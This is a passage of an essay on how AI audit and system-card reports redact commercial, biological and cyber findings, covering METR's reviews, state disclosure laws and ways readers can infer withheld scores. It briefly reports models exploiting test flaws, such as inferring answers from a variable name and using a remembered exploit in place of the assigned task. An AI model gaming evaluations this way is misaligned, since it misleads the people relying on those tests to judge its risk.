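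METR can't easily reassure readers that no participant left, because its silence in another round would then suggest that one had. Like an agency that will neither confirm nor deny, it has to keep quiet in both cases. This works less well in later rounds, because the first report named the four participants. METR tentatively plans another round for late 2026, and if one of the four is missing, readers will ask why.

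METR was unusually frank about why it made these concessions. It depends on good relationships with the companies, which affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

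The companies received a draft of METR's report a week before publication but had no right to approve or block it, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed the Opus 4.6 reviews. METR also reported that it had more direct access to confidential information than in earlier projects. A company may have agreed to give up its veto because it could control the disclosure of its own facts and withdraw quietly, though METR doesn't describe the arrangement as a bargain.

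### A list of what was missing

For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used a third approach. The report stated that redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, then listed them by kind in a comment on LessWrong:

- further details and the exact wording of a checklist of assumptions about the model
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
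- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato considered the review that led to these cuts reasonable for a public report that was not meant as strong formal oversight.

A later publication partly filled the first gap. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot that October, it printed the checklist it had used, which it described as similar to the one for GPT-5. Readers can now get a fair idea of the wording that METR had removed. This seems to have done no harm, and METR presumably understood that it could happen. But an assessor who reuses a test or questionnaire should expect that publishing it once will help readers reconstruct it in other reports that withhold it.

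### What each approach lets readers check

| | Opus 4.6 report | Four-company report | GPT-5 report, with Sato's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where text is missing | Shown by footnotes | Shown only if METR thought it highly relevant | Not in the list |
| What is missing | A reason for each cut, and often the subject | Not stated for most cuts | Three kinds of material |
| Number of cuts | Five | Not stated | Not in the list |
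| Who judged whether the cuts mattered | METR, reviewing Anthropic's text | METR, for its own text | METR, for its own text |

The footnotes give outsiders the most to check, since a reader can count them, question a label, and see which argument relies on hidden evidence. They also reveal the most to someone trying to work out what is missing. That risk was small for the Opus 4.6 report, where most of the secrets were commercial and METR thought they mattered little to the conclusions, but it might be large for a report on a dangerous capability.

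The summary statement avoids that leak, but readers have almost no way to check it. They can't look for suspicious gaps in the arguments because METR doesn't mark most of the cuts. METR could have given the total number of cuts across all four companies, which would have shown readers how much the statement covered while revealing little about any one company.

A list of redactions by kind falls between the other two. It doesn't show which paragraphs were redacted, but it lets readers judge whether the kind of material removed could change a conclusion. Long extracts from a model's reasoning might well change one, while the exact wording of a questionnaire probably wouldn't. The list of GPT-5 redactions also had the drawback of appearing in a forum comment, where someone who read only the report would miss it.

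In the last row, METR was judging another organisation's decisions when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions, but in the other two reports it was vouching for cuts to its own text, which it had accepted from companies whose cooperation it needs. It may have been right about all of those cuts, but no separate reviewer checked them.

### Later reports

Anthropic has since published broader risk reports. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists an entire appendix as redacted. Anthropic removed even its title, though the titles of the neighbouring appendices hint at the subject. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on AI systems that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader with only the summary could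 not have found.

The February report also had a more serious omission, which Anthropic couldn't have marked as a redaction because it didn't know about it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had run its models for eleven months without their usual biological safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its next risk report, on 14 August 2026. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but conceded that the February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and revised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

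For the August report, Anthropic tried a different kind of reviewer, an instance of its own Mythos 5 model with access to internal messages, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. A reviewer with this access can check the redactions and may also find relevant facts that were never in the draft. However, the review took only 24 minutes, and the reviewer was a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, a conflict of interest that it pointed out itself.

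The model described the section it reviewed as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident when it could have published an abstract version. The model rated this incident among the most informative about whether Claude behaves as its developer intends.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. Readers now know that the incident happened and that it may matter a great deal, but not what it was. No outside reviewer seems to have said whether Anthropic was right to withhold the details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of these reports, had not done so when the article appeared.

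## Withholding biological and cyber findings from an AI audit report

Findings about biology and hacking are harder to redact than the commercial secrets in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, because the redacted detail could help an attacker.

### What developers publish now

A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, meaning that it might significantly help a novice create a known threat. For hacking, Astra was the first model to reach the more serious Critical level. OpenAI had told the public in August that it could not rule this out, and wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had reached that conclusion only the night before. The public therefore learned Astra's likely cyber level weeks before seeing the evidence.

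The system card gives these kinds of detail:

| | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | High | Critical |
| Scores | Results for each test, with the score that would cause concern | Results for each test, judged against a written definition of Critical |
| Tasks | Number, format and origin of the questions | Number and type of targets |
| Elicitation (how testers got the model to do its best) | Tools and, for some tests, a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Tools, web access, up to 64 helper agents, and the hours taken |
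| Failures | A clue in one test that gave away part of the answer | A perfect score that remembered flaws may have inflated |
| Withheld | Detailed attack scenarios | Product names, configurations and how the exploits work |

OpenAI discloses less about biological attack scenarios than about hacking scenarios. It wrote three detailed biological scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and withheld all three as information hazards. It outlines its hacking scenarios, such as disrupting industrial control systems, but withholds the specific flaws that Astra found. Software makers can fix those flaws, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen.

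Withholding a product's name may not hide much when few products fit the description, as with the virtual machine monitor left unnamed in Anthropic's Mythos Preview announcement. OpenAI discloses that Astra broke into an unnamed browser after 29 hours, and into its official stable release after another 12, but it describes the browser as widely used, and only a few browsers are.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a test called Firefox 147, after a version of the browser. Naming the product does little harm if its makers have already fixed the flaws the test covers. The UK's AI Security Institute revealed less in its brief statement about weapons instructions.

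Outside testers also have to decide what to withhold. SecureBio's summary in the Astra card says that a version of Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full credit on a test called Advanced Screening Evasion. The summary doesn't describe the answer, and adds that experts doubted it would work well in practice. Publishing this result warns the people who run screening systems, but it also tells attackers that the model might help them.

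### What STREAM asks for

Developers run such tests partly to meet commitments, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The score reflects only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it lets readers see that the design is bad.

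A developer loses no points for omitting hazardous details if it gives them to an independent party that provides a statement for the report. It can do this for any criterion when it reasonably believes that publishing the information would be against the public interest.

The value of the arrangement depends on what the independent party writes. "We received the questions" would tell readers almost nothing. "We regraded 50 answers and agreed with the developer on 47" would tell them a good deal, without revealing a single question. OpenAI writes that it shared its biological scenarios with "select trusted third parties for feedback and validation", but that passage doesn't name them or report what they thought. (STREAM covers test results, so it doesn't strictly apply to scenarios.)

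STREAM also calls for a sample question and answer. The developer may redact most of the sample, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the report must also state whether the sample is typical of the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' made-up example, a note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A note like this is a good substitute for hazardous text because it shows readers how hard the question is while giving an attacker very little.

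### What the state laws allow

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and of the results, when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

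An honest description of a redaction can point to the hazard, as the "public safety" label did in the earlier example. For instance, "name of a virus" would narrow the search considerably. The second half of the rule lets a developer say less when the description itself would be dangerous. But if the developer uses this exception only for its worst findings, the unusually vague notices will show readers which findings those are. The developer would do better to use the same vague notice for every redaction of test details.

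SB 53 may also rule out decoys, such as the random black bars that one of Sanchez's readers suggested, because it requires each redaction to be necessary. A developer could argue that decoys are necessary to protect the real secret, but it would have to defend withholding harmless text from the public.

Leaving a detail out of a summary from the start is easier than redacting it, because there is no gap to mark or explain. SB 53 requires only summaries, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee pointed out that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. The main limit on such omissions is the bill's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

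The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction rule almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

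The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed by the state Senate has the same redaction rule. The auditor can read unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer itself publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

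Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which describes the enacted law, confirms that annual audits begin in 2028 and that the developer must publish a summary. A description of the law by Carahsoft, a software reseller, adds that the developer must also publish the redacted report.

### An invented report that gives away its missing score

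In a hypothetical audit, an auditor gives a model 500 tasks, 100 in each of five categories, and the model passes 310. The auditor withholds the score for one category because an attacker would learn from it how far to rely on the model for that kind of work.

| Category | Tasks passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reading laboratory results | 80 |
| Planning routine experiments | 75 |
| Repairing software | 70 |
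| Finding software flaws | 45 |
| Specialist biology | withheld for public safety |
| Total | 310 of 500 |

The four published scores add up to 270, so the missing one is 40. The same subtraction would work on a table of results in the Astra card. OpenAI reports that Astra broke 10 of 22 targets in a test called Sandbox Bench. The 10 were four runtimes, five file parsers and one network proxy. OpenAI published all three counts, but if it had withheld one, readers could have found it by subtracting the other two from 10.

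Removing the total from the invented report helps only if nobody publishes the total elsewhere. If the developer advertises a pass rate of 62%, rounded to the nearest whole number, the total must be between 308 and 312, so the missing score must be between 38 and 42.

The auditor could instead use complementary suppression and withhold a second score. The protection depends on which one it chooses:

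| Second score withheld | Sum of the two hidden scores | Possible range for specialist biology | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (45) | 85 | 0 to 85 | 42.5 |
| Repairing software (70) | 110 | 10 to 100 | 55 |
| Planning routine experiments (75) | 115 | 15 to 100 | 57.5 |
| Reading laboratory results (80) | 120 | 20 to 100 | 60 |

The 45 is a poor choice to withhold because it is close to the secret score. A reader who splits the remaining 85 passes equally will guess 42.5, which is almost right. Withholding the 70 instead leaves the widest range of possible values, and an equal split gives a guess that is 15 points too high. Either way, the public loses a harmless score about software repair.

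Coarser bands avoid that loss. If the auditor reports every category as 0–24, 25–49, 50–74 or 75–100, specialist biology falls in the 25–49 band, along with finding software flaws. Publishing the exact total would not narrow that range, because the other four scores, given their bands, could add up to anything from 225 to 323. But the auditor has to use bands for every category, because if it published the other four scores exactly, readers could again work out the biology score from the total.

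Readers learn more about the dangerous category from bands than from complementary suppression, because they can see that the model passes at least a quarter of its tasks. If that is too much to disclose, the auditor has to withhold two scores. Otherwise, it can publish five bands and an overall result of 50–74%.

### Testing the repaired report

The repaired report still withholds the exact scores and the branch of biology that the fifth category covers. Before publishing it, the auditor should look for ways a reader could work out either one.

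Task numbers, file names and chart legends can reveal the subject even when the main text doesn't. OpenAI found a leak of this kind in one of its own tests of Astra. Each problem listed five candidate proteins, only one of which would bind to its target. The model wasn't told how many would bind, but some interim versions inferred this from a variable name that included "single_true". Alphabetical order can also reveal withheld information, as it did in the index to the Maxwell deposition.

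Readers can sometimes narrow down a withheld score by comparing a corrected report with earlier versions. Suppose the auditor discovers that it wrongly failed the model on 12 specialist biology tasks. It publishes that number in a correction and moves the category up to the band that starts at 50. Readers can now work out that the original score was between 38 and 49 and that the new one is between 50 and 61. The auditor could avoid this by leaving the number of tasks out of the correction.

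Such corrections are common. OpenAI revised its health scores on 22 September after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly, and earlier that month it had removed a chart from another section. It lists these changes openly, which is good practice, but anyone who saved the first version can compare it with the revised one. The Illinois bill would make comparisons easier by requiring developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. An auditor should therefore check each new version against all the earlier ones.

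Readers may be able to work out a withheld score from other publications. For example, if an older report gave the previous model's specialist biology score as 28 and the developer announces that its new model gained 12 points in every category, the new model's score must be 40.

Two testers can also together reveal something that neither meant to publish. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, while other testers may count them as failures. If one tester reports that a model answered 50% of all questions correctly, and another reports 62.5% for the same answers with refusals left out, readers can work out that the model refused 20% of the questions (1 − 50/62.5). An attacker may find that figure more useful than either score. The auditor, the developer and any outside testers should agree on the level of detail before any of them publishes.

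The auditor can give an AI model the repaired report and web access, then ask it to name the hidden branch of biology. Repeating the test with web access alone shows how much the report adds. If the model names the right branch in 18 of 40 attempts with the report (45%) but only 6 of 40 without it (15%), the report makes the branch easier to guess and needs more work.

Testing the redactions with one model isn't enough, since Rollings and Oard found that deletions that defeated one system often failed against another. A model may also refuse to guess about dangerous biology, and the auditor could mistake the refusal for an inability to guess. Testing a version that doesn't refuse avoids this. The auditor must keep the test records private, because a correct guess reveals what was withheld. Redactions that pass may still fail later, because the report will still be online when better models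 arrive.

### Three ways to share the details

An auditor can reduce what the public report gives away by publishing less and showing the rest to selected people. Each of these approaches leaves the public with something it can't check:

| Approach | Who sees the withheld details | What the public can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template for every model | Nobody outside the audit | Whether the auditor graded the tasks correctly, and how much a model has changed within a band |
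| A confidential annex | A government body | Whether officials read it, understood it or disagreed with it |
| Managed access | Vetted researchers | Whether the vetting was fair, and what the researchers found but couldn't publish |

A fixed template is a form of pooling. The auditor publishes the same rows in the same words for every model, so the form of the report doesn't reveal a bad result. The template also suits a law like California's, which requires summaries, because the auditor doesn't need decoy redactions. But the public loses detail about good results as well as bad ones.

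Templates also go out of date. For Astra, OpenAI decided to retire two of its three tests of biological design and introduced three new ones. It also dropped older hacking tests that had become too easy. If an auditor drops a row from its template just after an alarming result, readers may guess why. The auditor could avoid this by revising the template only on dates announced in advance.

A confidential annex gives the details to someone with the power to act on them. The redaction rules in the three states don't require one. California, for example, requires developers to keep the unredacted text but doesn't require them to send it to anyone. Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. It therefore doesn't cover the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must regularly send to California's emergency office.

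The government body could publish a short statement giving the date of its review, what it examined and whether it agreed with the auditor. It would have to do this after every review, or readers would take its silence as disagreement.

Managed access, as in the scheme for Microsoft's redesigned toxin sequences, brings in more reviewers, who may notice mistakes that one official body would miss. But strict conditions can make the access much less useful. The Illinois bill allows auditors to be barred from taking notes or copies, and a researcher under the same rule would struggle to regrade 500 tasks. Restrictions on hacking details can end once most owners of the affected systems have installed a fix, but there may be no date when restrictions on biological details can end.

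### The case for publishing more

Much of what outsiders need to judge a test is harmless. STREAM's criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, who graded the answers, how human experts performed, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. None of this would normally help anyone make a weapon. Yet McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports frequently omit basic facts about their methods. The need to withhold hazardous details can't explain most of those omissions.

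Publishing too little can also reverse the conclusion a reader draws. One of the Astra tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually gain only by doing the work. OpenAI set the level of concern at 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63.33%, but if refusals count as successes, it gets 16 more questions right and scores 90%. A reader who saw only the first figure could not know that the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

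Reporting failures helps readers in a similar way. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it remembered. The warning describes a fault in the test and gives an attacker almost no help. The same is true of the "single_true" mistake, which OpenAI gave as one reason for retiring that test.

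*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, argues that more public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. An independent party that reads the details privately can also suggest improvements, but only within its own expertise. McCaslin and colleagues also argue that outsiders need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. A government that knows only that a model is "High risk" may needlessly restrict useful biology research.

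They cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, as a warning about safety claims that outsiders can't examine. A developer that withholds its questions, grading and elicitation methods together asks for similar trust, even if each omission seems reasonable on its own. It could withhold the questions and still publish how it graded the answers.
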